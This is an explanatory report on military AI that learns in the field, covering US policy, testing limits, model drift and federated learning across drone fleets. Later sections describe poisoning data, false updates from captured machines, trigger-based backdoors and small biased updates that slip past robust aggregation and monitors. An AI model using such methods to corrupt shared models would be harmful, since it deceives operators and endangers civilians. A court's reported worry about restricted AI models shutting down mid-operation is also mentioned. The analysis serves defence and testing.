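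On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security that replaced one from the Biden administration. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. A briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), says the memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the memorandum's support for civil liberties is only rhetorical.

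NSPM-11 also required the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons. Steckler says the deadline is September 2026, but there is no public report of a new version.

On 30 September 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, the highest rank in regular use. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* that the command is meant to deal with a buying process that can't keep up with technology. Two weeks later, it emerged that each service would set up its own branch of the command, as Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

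These measures concern AI and autonomy in general. A force could follow much of this policy by buying large numbers of drones with frozen models, and the policy's supporters do not necessarily favour weapons that learn.

### What slows the US military down

Steckler sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups, using autonomous drones as the main example. Three of the groups directly concern testing, trust or human supervision.

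| Bottleneck | Example | Testing or trust? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object detectors that fit on small onboard computers perform about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions | Indirectly |
| Cultural inertia | The Army kept pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones until 2025, though some units had stopped taking the drones to war | No |
| Bureaucratic processes | The Replicator drone programme had to use the services' existing contracts | Indirectly |
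| Political obstacles | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an ageing surveillance drone | No |
| Industrial challenges | American drone makers depend on Chinese batteries and rare earth minerals | No |
| Testing and evaluation | The Fire Scout uncrewed helicopter first flew in 2013, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019 | Testing |
| Integration | In 2024, a US warship's captain put off an AI software update during fighting with the Houthis in Yemen | Trust |
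| Oversight | Pilots waited five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s | Human supervision |

Distributed learning without labels would relieve only part of one bottleneck, the shortage of usable data, which Steckler counts among the technical problems. It would not help with building factories, rewriting contracts or persuading Congress. LUCAS, a cheap American attack drone, went from a contract to combat in less than a year. Field learning played no part in that quick turnaround, and the drone's maker, a small company, copied an Iranian design.

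Learning in the field could also make an AI system harder to trust. The warship's captain delayed the update because of uncertainty about using the system in combat, even though it was a single update from engineers who could explain what they had changed. A captain would have much more reason to be uncertain about a system that updated itself every few minutes.

Testing slows fielding, and advocates of speed are most tempted to cut it. In May 2025, the Pentagon ordered cuts of nearly 74 percent to the staff of its weapons-testing office and 80 percent to the office's budget. Steckler opposes such cuts and recommends that testing and oversight be "modernized, not eliminated". Switchblade, an attack drone that Replicator bought, illustrates the risk of testing too little. Its early tests were too limited, and it performed poorly against the heavy jamming in Ukraine. Lengthy testing also has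 drawbacks. Fire Scout took six years to clear, and the Navy then used it only briefly before deciding in 2024 to get rid of it.

Ukraine's quick approvals suggest a compromise for cheap drones. One soldier told Steckler that if something goes wrong, "we simply stop using it". This works when the failure is obvious, such as a drone falling out of the sky, and a pilot is there to see it. If a model slowly began to confuse ambulances with trucks, the failure would be less visible, and units might keep using it for weeks.

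Too much enthusiasm has risks beyond wasted money. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that soldiers who don't fully understand how such systems fail could use them too early and accidentally escalate a conflict. CSET also expects that many of the Pentagon's AI projects will never reach the field, so pressure for speed may produce fewer learning weapons than either side of the debate assumes.

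### The dispute with Anthropic

Some companies that build advanced AI have also objected. Anthropic relaxed its terms for national security customers but kept contractual bans on using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans. It bans the first use because it considers today's AI too unreliable for autonomous weapons.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reconstructs the dispute from a court opinion. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused. In March, Hegseth formally declared the company's products a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered their removal within 180 days.

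Hegseth had issued the two designations under different laws, and the courts have ruled differently on them. In August, a federal judge in California struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

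On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary almost unlimited power over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to grant the request. Morse predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), that it probably would.

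Anthropic objected to specific uses of military AI, not to military AI in general, and Claude was part of the Maven system that US forces used in Iran. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed Pentagon contracts without the restrictions Anthropic wanted, and both faced criticism and resignations as a result. It can also be hard to say what such restrictions cover because, as Just Security points out, people do not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

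The appeals court upheld the Pentagon's right to exclude a supplier, which is a separate matter from whether AI is reliable enough to choose targets. Anthropic's objection also applies to weapons with frozen models, so it doesn't depend on any special danger from learning in the field. But the majority's worry about unexpected failures is relevant to both sides, because a weapon that changes its own model could fail unexpectedly during an operation even if its developer had placed no limits on its use.

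## Can a system that keeps changing be tested and relied on?

Reliability is how often a system does its job under given conditions. Predictability is whether its users can foresee what it will do, including when it will fail. A weapon that changes its own model puts both at risk, and an update can improve one while reducing the other.

Suppose one drone misclassifies 50 of every 1,000 vehicles, all of them in fog, while another misclassifies only 30, but with no visible pattern. The second drone is more reliable, but the first is more predictable and may well be safer, because a commander can keep it on the ground in fog.

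Suppose the drone in the fog example learns in the field and cuts its errors from 50 to 30. Those 30 may include vehicles it used to classify correctly. A crew that had learned to distrust the drone in fog would then be checking the wrong cases. A frozen model may do badly when conditions change, but it still gives the same answer to the same picture, so the crew's experience with it stays useful. Machines that learn separately may also come to behave differently from one another. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, notes that repeated training on the same data can produce different models.

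### How a group can change its contents

A system can become less reliable without any outward sign. Suppose a roadside camera measures the lengths of passing vehicles, and software splits the latest few hundred into two groups without using labels. Half are cars averaging 4.5 metres, and half are armoured vehicles averaging 9.5 metres. The software divides them at the midpoint, 7 metres. An analyst looks at some of the pictures and names the group of longer vehicles "military".

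Then an equal number of delivery vans, averaging 6.5 metres, replace the armoured vehicles. The software splits the new traffic into two groups again, and the line between them moves to 5.5 metres, midway between 4.5 and 6.5. The vans fall into the group of longer vehicles, which is still named "military". A frozen model would have kept the line at 7 metres and correctly treated the vans as civilian.

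The software's own score gives no lasting warning. Clustering methods commonly measure fit by the average of

(x − m)²

where x is a vehicle's length and m is the average length of its group. To keep the sums simple, say that half the vehicles of each type are 0.2 metres longer than average and half are 0.2 metres shorter. With cars and armoured vehicles, the score is 0.2² = 0.04, and lower is better. When the vans arrive, they are about 2 metres from the nearest group average, so the score jumps to 2.04. Then the software moves the line, and the score returns to 0.04. By this measure, the update that turned every van into a military vehicle was a great improvement.

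A different score calculated from the lengths could not separate the good update from the dangerous one either. The gap between the group averages has shrunk from 5 metres to 2, so an alarm could detect that the traffic had changed. But if the newcomers had been small armoured vehicles with exactly the same lengths as the vans, every such score would have come out the same, yet the name "military" would have been right. Telling the two cases apart takes further information, such as a person's check of a picture or a reading from a sensor that can detect armour.

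The same thing could happen to a network of radios. In Thornton and Jakubisin's simulation, the server names the groups only after training, using its reference set. If a force kept those names while the radios continued learning, the group named "radar" could come to include signals nobody had checked.

### Learning from its own guesses

Errors can grow faster when a model trains on its own answers as if they were correct labels, instead of on real measurements, because each wrong answer teaches it to give similar wrong answers. If each round produced 10 percent more errors than the last, an error rate of 2 percent would reach 13 percent after 20 rounds and pass 50 percent after 34. At one round every ten seconds, 34 rounds would take less than six minutes. Real errors do not grow so steadily, and good data can outweigh a few bad guesses, so researchers have to measure what happens over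 long runs.

Test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts itself to unlabelled inputs, can eventually make the model worse, but early tests were too short to show this. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) used a longer test, with 7.5 million images in which one kind of corruption gradually changes into another, much as fog turns to rain. All but one of the adaptation methods tested eventually did worse than a model that never adapted.

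One of the failures was ETA, a version of the EATA method that learns only from fairly confident predictions. On an older, shorter test, ETA classified 43.8 percent of images correctly, compared with 18.0 percent for a frozen model. On the medium-difficulty version of the long test, ETA classified 1.1 percent correctly and the frozen model 17.3 percent. Anyone who had approved ETA based on the short test would have fielded a system that became almost useless.

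Press and colleagues then tried a simple remedy, using the same training score as ETA but resetting the model to its original values every 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the medium-difficulty test rose from 1.1 to 38.9 percent, and across all their tests this method did as well as or better than the more sophisticated ones.

Resetting a model on a fixed schedule throws away useful learning along with the errors. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, therefore reset a model only when it starts putting unusually many inputs into a few classes, compared with its recent average. They also reset only part of the network, starting with the layers nearest the output, where the damage from wrong labels tends to begin. On the hardest version of the long test, a model that never adapted got about 1 percent of images right. An existing adaptation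 method reached 12.5 percent without resets, 15.4 percent with periodic resets and 22.2 percent with selective ones, a large gain that still left nearly four images in five wrong.

Lim and colleagues acknowledge that, without labels, a model that has collapsed into a few answers looks the same as a correct model whose inputs belong to only a few classes. They accept some false alarms because extra resets did little harm in their experiments and sometimes helped. On the camera, their alarm would probably go off when the vans arrived, because with the line still at 7 metres every vehicle would fall into the same group. A reset would leave the line at 7 metres, but the next update would move it to 5.5. Half the traffic would then fall into each group again, so the alarm would stop even though the camera was still classifying the vans as military.

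Another common safeguard delays the trouble instead of preventing it. Many methods keep two copies of the model. A "student" adapts to each new batch of images by learning to match the answers of a steadier "teacher", and the teacher slowly absorbs the student's values:

new teacher = 0.999 × old teacher + 0.001 × student

The original model makes up 37 percent of the teacher after 1,000 steps (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and less than 1 percent after 5,000. By then the student is learning almost entirely from a mixture of earlier students, including their mistakes.

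Sójka, Masana and colleagues compared this design with one in which the teacher never changes (*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, 2026). They ran both through a standard series of corrupted images once, and then 20 times in a row. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

| Design | One pass | Twenty passes |
|---|---|---|
| Model that never adapts | 18.0 | 18.0 |
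| Student with a slowly changing teacher | 27.3 | 7.9 |
| Student with a fixed teacher | 28.8 | 31.3 |

The student kept adapting and did not collapse when the teacher was fixed. Sójka and colleagues also tried a teacher that changed ten times more slowly than usual. In one experiment, the slower teacher did better than the fixed one over 20 passes but much worse by 100, so even a fairly long test can favour a design that would fail on a longer mission.

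The successful designs all repeatedly return to the original model. That works as long as the original remains a good guide, which is least likely when an enemy has changed the most. It is also unclear how far these results apply to other kinds of unsupervised learning, because all three studies used image classifiers that learned from their own predictions. Thornton and Jakubisin's radios learn by rebuilding signals, so they do not depend on guessed labels and may be less prone to collapse. Their simulation of eighty rounds is too short to tell.

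### How one machine's error reaches the fleet

Sharing can spread a local mistake to machines that had no part in it. Suppose ten cameras share their dividing lines. Nine of them still see cars and armoured vehicles, have measured 100 vehicles each, and put the line at 7 metres. The tenth stands on a busy road where vans have replaced the armoured vehicles. It has measured 900 vehicles and puts the line at 5.5 metres. Federated averaging weights each camera by the number of vehicles it has measured, so the shared line is

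(900 × 7 + 900 × 5.5) / 1,800 = 6.25 metres

The shortest vans are 6.3 metres long, so all ten cameras would now classify vans as military, including cameras that had never recorded one. If every camera had equal weight, the dividing line would be at 6.85 metres and the vans would still be classified as civilian.

Averaging can therefore dilute an error as well as spread it. *The Built-In Robustness of Decentralized Federated Averaging to Bad Data* (2025) examines peers that average their models when some hold corrupted data, and its title suggests that averaging can withstand such data. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Task-Free Federated Continual Forecasting via Two-Tier Replay* (2026) deliberately uses dilution. When one machine's data change, every machine joins the next update, because combining changes from only the affected machines could harm those whose data stayed the same.

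*FLUX* (2025), a paper on federated learning under distribution shift, warns that adapting a shared model without labels is often unstable, and that contrastive training can break down on small batches. A drone might collect batches that small on a short flight.

Faulty equipment can do similar damage without enemy tampering. *Beyond Parameter Space* (2026) lists defective data pipelines, incorrect labels and faulty image capture among the causes of corrupted updates. In *Beyond Easy Clients*, Tun, Thwal and colleagues (2026) simulated eight wheeled robots that learned to reach a goal without hitting anything, and averaged the robots' models over 60 rounds. With all eight working, the shared model succeeded in 68.7 percent of attempts across five layouts. When one robot moved at random during training, as if a motor had failed, success fell to 55.0 percent.

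The damage barely showed in easy conditions, so a crew that tested its robots on an open field before a mission would have missed it. In an empty arena, the shared model succeeded in 99.0 percent of attempts, down from 99.2 percent. In a grid of obstacles, success fell from 61.4 to 33.6 percent.

Tun and colleagues avoided the damage by combining updates differently, and their method succeeded in 75.6 percent of attempts despite the broken robot. Each robot tests the shared model 200 times before training and its own new version 200 times after. The server then gives more weight to updates from robots whose training raised the score, especially in places where the shared model did badly. The first 200 trials take up about 15 percent of each round.

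This method needs a score that reflects real success, which a robot can get by registering whether it reached the goal or hit an obstacle. A camera that sorts vehicles without labels can only measure fit, and the camera on the busy road improved its fit from 2.04 to 0.04. The method would therefore give extra weight to the one camera that had gone wrong.

### Eighty models in thirteen minutes

Testers can measure how often a system fails, but rare failures take many trials to rule out. If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that failures are rarer than 1 in 1,000, testers need enough trials that a system with exactly that failure rate would have no more than a 5 percent chance of passing:

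0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ 2,995

The testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 if they plan to allow one failure. At ten minutes a flight, 3,000 flights would take 500 hours.

The result applies to the model that made those flights. If the model changes, some of the evidence may still be relevant, but testers can't tell how much without knowing what the change does. This is why the Pentagon requires new tests when machine learning changes a system's operating state. In Thornton and Jakubisin's simulation, a new model arrives every ten seconds, which makes 80 models in about 13 minutes. Testing each from scratch would take 240,000 trials.

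A computer can run a small classifier on 3,000 stored images in seconds, but those images don't include the new things that learning in the field is meant to handle. Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a bad model will pass at some point. A model that fails 1 time in 1,000 has about a 5 percent chance of passing 3,000 trials without a failure. If all 80 models were that bad, about four would pass.

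Testers could instead test the learning process as a whole by running it many times under different conditions and counting how often it ended with an acceptable model. The same arithmetic applies, so they would need about 3,000 successful runs to show that fewer than 1 run in 1,000 goes wrong. Thornton and Jakubisin ran their main experiment five times. Even if all five runs had succeeded, they would show with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than 45 percent of runs go wrong.

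This approach is promising because simulated runs are cheap and testing can finish before the system is fielded. But the runs contain only the surprises the designers thought of, so a simulation without vans would never reveal the camera's mistake.

### Which safeguards would catch the vans?

Engineers have four main ways to contain a model that changes. They can limit what can change, test each update before accepting it, return to an earlier version, or monitor the system while it runs. The table applies an example of each to the camera and adds a fifth option, in which a person labels some of the new vehicles. The new vehicles are either vans or small armoured vehicles of the same length.

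| Safeguard | If the newcomers are vans | If they are small armoured vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the line between 6.8 and 7.2 metres | Right: civilian | Wrong: civilian |
| Test updates on stored pictures of cars and large armoured vehicles | Wrong: military | Right: military |
| Return to the original line every hour | Right until the next update | Wrong until the next update |
| Treat a vehicle as military only if a frozen copy of the original model agrees | Right: civilian | Wrong: civilian |
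| Have a person label a few newcomers | Right | Right |

The camera's data are the same for both kinds of newcomer, so each automatic safeguard treats both the same way. Each therefore risks a mistake with one kind, and which kind depends on the safeguard chosen.

Limits work best when they apply to behaviour. The camera could move only one dividing line and still misclassified every van, so restricting the number of adjustable values isn't enough. Singh and colleagues limit both the adjustable values and the behaviour, by freezing the robot's main model and letting the robot add only skills close to those it already has. They also offer mathematical proofs of "locality", roughly that a new skill affects only similar situations, and "bounded authority", roughly that it has limited control over the robot. The proofs depend on stated assumptions, so testers would have to check that these hold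 in the field.

A test before each update can catch only the errors that its examples reveal. With the line at 5.5 metres, the camera still sorts every stored car and every large armoured vehicle correctly, so the bad update passes with a perfect score. The Department of Defense's manual calls for an independent test set that developers never see, that includes unfamiliar examples and that grows over time. This would help, provided somebody collects and labels the new examples before the system encounters them in action.

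Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, requires someone to notice the fault and work out when it began, because going back one version is useless if the drift started 40 versions ago. In a fleet, a machine that is out of contact misses the order to go back and may reintroduce the bad model when it reconnects. Periodic resets don't require anyone to notice a fault, but if the vans are still on the road, the camera will make the same mistake at its next update. Rollback also can't undo an attack that the bad model has already caused.

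A run-time monitor is a separate program, ideally simple enough to test thoroughly, that checks the system's actions against fixed rules and can override them. It can turn a drone back at the edge of its permitted area or stop a boat from running aground. But it can't confirm that a vehicle is military unless it has a better way to identify vehicles than the model it monitors.

A monitor can also compare a learning model with a frozen copy of the original. Lim and colleagues calculate how often the two disagree and use that figure to adjust the learning, but a force could also use it to trigger an alarm. Once the camera had moved its line, it would disagree with its frozen copy on every van, which is half of all the traffic. The alarm would also go off if the camera had learned something useful, so it should prompt a person to check the change rather than trigger an automatic correction.

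A cautious default would be for a weapon to attack only what both the learning model and the frozen one classify as a target. Learning could then remove targets but not add them. This would protect the vans and also let a drone learn that a certain kind of vehicle is an ambulance. But the weapon could not learn to attack an enemy's new vehicles, and that ability is a large part of what advocates want from field learning.

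### What civil regulators allow

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which regulates civil aviation, published guidance in 2024 that covers only machine learning models that finish learning before approval and then stay frozen. Engineers can retrain a model later, but they have to show that the new version is safe before it flies. The guidance offers no route to approval for a system that keeps learning in flight.

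The US Food and Drug Administration allows more flexibility for medical devices. Since a 2022 change in the law, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. In its December 2024 guidance, the agency asks the manufacturer to describe the planned changes, explain how it will develop and test each one, and assess the risks. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The plan can include updates that software installs automatically. A significant change outside the plan normally needs a new application.

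For example, a company might plan to retrain its tumour-detection software on images from new scanners, provided each version finds at least 95 percent of the tumours in a fixed test set. The regulator reviews the limits and the test once, instead of reviewing every version. This is close to testing the learning process, except that each version still has to pass the test.

Under a similar plan, a military radio network could relearn its signal groups as long as it still recognised friendly signals and delivered enough messages. If it failed to do either, it would return to its previous version. The approach suits targeting less well because a force may never find out what its drone hit, whereas a biopsy can eventually show whether the tumour software was right.

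The European rule may also be less of a disadvantage in civil aviation than it would be in war. Civil aircraft face changing weather and runways, but not an enemy adapting to defeat them. A military force that kept its jammers unchanged between reviews could lose to an enemy that kept updating its own.

### US military testing

The US Department of Defense recognises the problem of testing systems that learn, but its policy has not solved it. Its manual concentrates on supervised learning, where the department considers testing methods most mature. The manual excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until methods for testing them improve, and its statement of scope doesn't mention unsupervised learning by name.

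The manual tells testers to assess a trained model "when intended learning is complete", but a fleet that learns throughout a mission never reaches that point. The manual also requires testers to describe emergent behaviour as a system learns from the data it encounters, and to keep pace with the model's development. The sixteen simulated radios would need a test every ten seconds to meet that last requirement.

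The Department of Defense's guidebook *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (February 2025) says that a model that is continuously refined needs continuous evaluation. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) lists "dynamic learning" as a challenge and recommends methods that include continuous testing and run-time monitors. It also covers testing after a system enters service. These recommendations are sensible, but the September guidebook states that it is not a directive.

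Continuous testing requires staff, and the Pentagon's weapons-testing office has far fewer than it did before the cuts of May 2025. It then had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The cuts left 30. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, shows that the number had risen to 45 by January 2026. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 weapon programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because the military had cancelled or merged some of them.

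Hegseth said the reorganisation would remove redundant work and save $300 million a year. GAO found that it did streamline some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense reports that electronic warfare was one of the areas with gaps. This is especially serious here because the case for learning in the field is strongest for jammers and radios.

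New kinds of weapon may also escape the office's attention. In a letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both critics of the cuts, cite GAO's figures on a fast-track route for developing weapons (Senator Warren's office, 2026). In February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 projects on that route were on the oversight list. Staff of the testing office told GAO they were concerned that the armed services could use the route to avoid some tests.

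Outsiders can now see less of the testing that does take place. Terrill (2026) reported in August, in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, that the Pentagon's testing office had removed all its public reports from its website. The Pentagon's office for overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

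These shortages could hold back the adoption the administration wants. Steckler argues that trust will determine how widely the military uses AI. According to GAO, the Pentagon plans to revise its weapons-testing policies by the end of 2026. The revised policies could specify how much a model may change before it must be retested, and who must label the new examples.

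## Can an enemy corrupt what the machines learn?

The roadside camera mistook vans for military vehicles because ordinary traffic changed, but an enemy could also change the traffic on purpose. A model that learns in the field takes its training data from places the enemy partly controls. In a fleet, it also takes updates from machines that the enemy may capture. Corrupting a model through either route is called poisoning.

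### Poisoned data, false updates and backdoors

An enemy can poison the data without access to the machine. Before the vans arrived, the camera's line was at 7 metres, the average length of all the cars and armoured vehicles. If the enemy then sends 16.5-metre lorries down the road until there are four for every armoured vehicle, the software regroups the traffic and the line settles at 11.75 metres, midway between the length of the lorries and the average length of all the other vehicles. The armoured vehicles are now in the same group as the cars, even though every measurement was accurate.

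An enemy must control one of the machines to send false updates. With a captured drone, they can send invented changes to the model, and the server has no recordings to check them against. Encryption and passwords don't prevent this if the drone still holds valid keys.

A backdoor is a hidden fault that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A vehicle classifier might work well except that it labels any vehicle with a certain painted stripe as civilian. An enemy could try to plant a backdoor through poisoned data or false updates. Ordinary tests are likely to miss it because few test images contain the trigger.

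*EmInspector* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two routes in a simulation of 25 machines that learned from unlabelled photographs. Poisoned photographs alone had little effect, partly because averaging with the other machines' updates diluted them. Hostile machines that sent false updates did far more damage. When a fifth of the machines were hostile, the finished model gave the attacker's chosen answer for 97 percent of pictures containing the trigger. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at about 70 percent, so its users would have had little reason to suspect an attack. On a harder set of pictures, with 100 kinds of object, the attack worked 75 percent of the time.

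These results suggest that captured machines are a bigger danger than staged scenes. But a staged convoy of lorries that passes every camera in a fleet poisons all their data, and averaging can't dilute the error because every machine shares it.

Allies can also pass on bad data without meaning to. Verma and colleagues suggest that a partner should accept another's examples if they increase the total number of correct ones. If a force has 1,000 examples, 950 of them correct, and an ally offers 500, 450 of them correct, the number of correct examples rises to 1,400, so the force should accept. This rule is sensible when the errors are random, but it would still accept the 50 bad examples if an enemy had planted them to create a backdoor.

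### Outvoting a hostile machine

Suppose ten machines each propose a change to one value in the shared model. Nine honest machines propose +0.1 and a captured one proposes −5. The mean is

(9 × 0.1 − 5) / 10 = −0.41

so one machine has reversed the decision of the other nine. The median, the middle of the ten proposals when they are put in order, is still +0.1. It would be the same if the captured machine had proposed −5,000.

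Computer scientists call a machine "Byzantine" if it may send anything. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that a single Byzantine machine can force any weighted average, including federated averaging, to any result. It proposes a replacement called Krum. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses the median and the trimmed mean. The table shows how many hostile machines each main method can tolerate.

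| Method | How it combines the changes | Hostile share tolerated | Out of 10 machines | Out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Adds them up, with or without weights | None | 0 | 0 |
| Median | Takes the middle proposal for each value in the model | Less than half | 4 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest proposals for each value and averages the rest | Up to the share dropped at each end | 4 at most | 1 |
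| Geometric median | Finds the point with the smallest total distance to all the changes | Less than half | 4 | 1 |
| Krum | Picks the one change that lies closest to its nearest neighbours | f machines out of n, if n > 2f + 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Bulyan | Selects candidates with Krum, then trims the extremes | f machines out of n, if n ≥ 4f + 3 | 1 | 0 |

Engineers often prefer Multi-Krum, which averages several of the changes that Krum ranks highest. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) contains the first mathematical proof that Multi-Krum is robust.

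The last column matters for small military networks. In Thornton and Jakubisin's simulation, the server combines averages from four relays, which is too few for Krum or Bulyan to protect it against even one hostile relay. A hostile radio below a relay would corrupt that relay's average before it reached the server. Blanchard and colleagues also assume that the server is honest, but the simulated radios choose one of themselves as server every ten seconds. Most of these rules were designed for powerful central servers, and *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026) calls robust aggregation on small devices an open problem.

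The guarantees depend on other assumptions too. Krum and Multi-Krum must be given the maximum number of hostile machines in advance, as *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) points out, but a commander can't know how many drones the enemy has captured. The original proofs also assume that all the honest machines draw their data from the same source, which is seldom true of drones over different terrain.

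Even under these assumptions, some damage is unavoidable. Yin and colleagues show that, for a standard class of learning problems, no method can reduce the error below roughly

α/√s + 1/√(sm)

where α is the hostile share, s is the number of examples on each machine and m is the number of machines. With a tenth of the machines hostile and 100 examples on each, the first term is 0.01. Going from ten machines to 1,000 cuts the second term from about 0.03 to 0.003 but leaves the first unchanged. A larger fleet therefore doesn't dilute the enemy's influence if the enemy holds the same share of it.

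Giving more weight to machines with more data can undo the protection. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested eight rules on groups of four to six hospitals, which are closer in size to a military coalition than the large groups in most studies. In one group, a single centre held 53.4 percent of the images, so under a weighted median it alone decided the result, even when every centre was honest. When that centre turned hostile, the shared model did little better than chance. The same would happen with the three drones whose samples numbered 100, 100 and 800. A captured drone could also report a false number of samples.

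Malkani also measured the damage from an attack separately from the loss of the attacker's honest data. When the same large centre turned hostile, accuracy under the unweighted robust rules fell by 2 to 4 percentage points because of the attack and by 7 to 10 points because the centre no longer contributed good data. Similarly, a fleet that ignored a captured drone would still lose what it would have learned from that drone's data.

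### Small changes in the same direction

Taking the median stops one machine from making a huge change, but it doesn't stop several machines from making small ones. If seven honest machines propose 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.16, their median is 0.10. If three hostile machines then each propose 0.05, the median of all ten falls to 0.07.

The hostile machines would have achieved the same result by proposing −5, but a server would have spotted that easily, whereas 0.05 lies within the honest range. If the same thing happened in each of eighty rounds, the value would rise by 5.6 instead of 8. Honest machines might correct part of the error as they retrained, but a steady bias can build up over many rounds even when no single round looks suspicious.

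A defence against large false updates can make a system more vulnerable to small ones. Malkani tested small, hidden changes of this kind on heart-disease data from four hospitals, one of them hostile. When the system combined the hospitals' updates by taking the median, which protects against large false updates, accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital fell by 9.5 points. It barely changed when the system used a plain average.

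According to *Fairis* (2026), robust rules all assume that hostile updates are statistical outliers. This is reasonable for a broken sensor, but a capable enemy will try to avoid standing out.

### Honest machines that look hostile

A machine that no enemy has corrupted may still send an unusual update because it has seen something new. Suppose nine drones over a familiar road each send an update of +0.1, and a tenth, which has just met a new type of enemy vehicle, sends +0.9. The median is still +0.1. The server discards the most useful of the ten updates because it is far from the others, which is also why it would discard an attack.

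Robust rules for combining what machines learn can seriously reduce accuracy even when no enemy is involved. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, trained models on handwritten digits across 20 honest machines with uneven data. Models trained with plain averaging recognised 98.8 percent of the digits, compared with 89.9 percent for Krum and 80.4 percent for the median, which are both robust rules. The models trained with the robust rules had largely learned the most common digits and ignored the rest.

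Hostile machines can exploit this weakness just by copying an honest one. When five of 25 machines copied the same honest machine, its experience counted six times. With uneven data, accuracy was 64.3 percent under the median and 37.3 percent under Krum, but 92.7 percent under plain averaging. No filter can reject the copies by their content without also rejecting the original.

To remedy this, Karimireddy and colleagues put the machines into random groups, average the changes within each group and then apply a robust rule to the averages. The averages resemble one another more than the individual changes do, so the rule is less likely to discard the same honest machine's changes every time. But one hostile machine corrupts its whole group's average. If two of 20 machines are hostile, grouping the machines in pairs can raise the corrupted share from a tenth of the changes to a fifth of the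 averages.

Another approach, centred clipping, keeps every machine's change but limits how far it can pull the result. It scored 98.8 percent in the test with no attackers and 91.5 percent against the copying machines. Malkani also found it the best compromise overall, provided the machines had equal weight. In the example of the ten drones, the unusual drone would still have some influence, but so would a captured one. Someone also has to set the limit before knowing how unusual the next genuine discovery will be.

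*FUSE* (2026) measured how often screening rejects updates from honest machines whose data the current model handles worst. In a fleet, these would include the drone that met the new vehicle. One common screen, based on the size of each update, rejected 22 to 36 percent of updates from these machines and caught 61 to 69 percent of hostile ones. *FUSE*'s own method rejected less than 10 percent and caught at least 86 percent. But a fleet that rejects even a few of its most unusual honest updates may still be slow to learn about a new threat.

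### Tampering without labels

Labels don't prevent poisoning. In *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025), false labels reduced the average accuracy of a network of vehicles to 53 percent, about the same as guessing. But labels can help a reviewer detect poisoning. A person can see that a picture of a tank is wrongly labelled "ambulance", and a test on labelled pictures can show that the model has become worse at recognising tanks.

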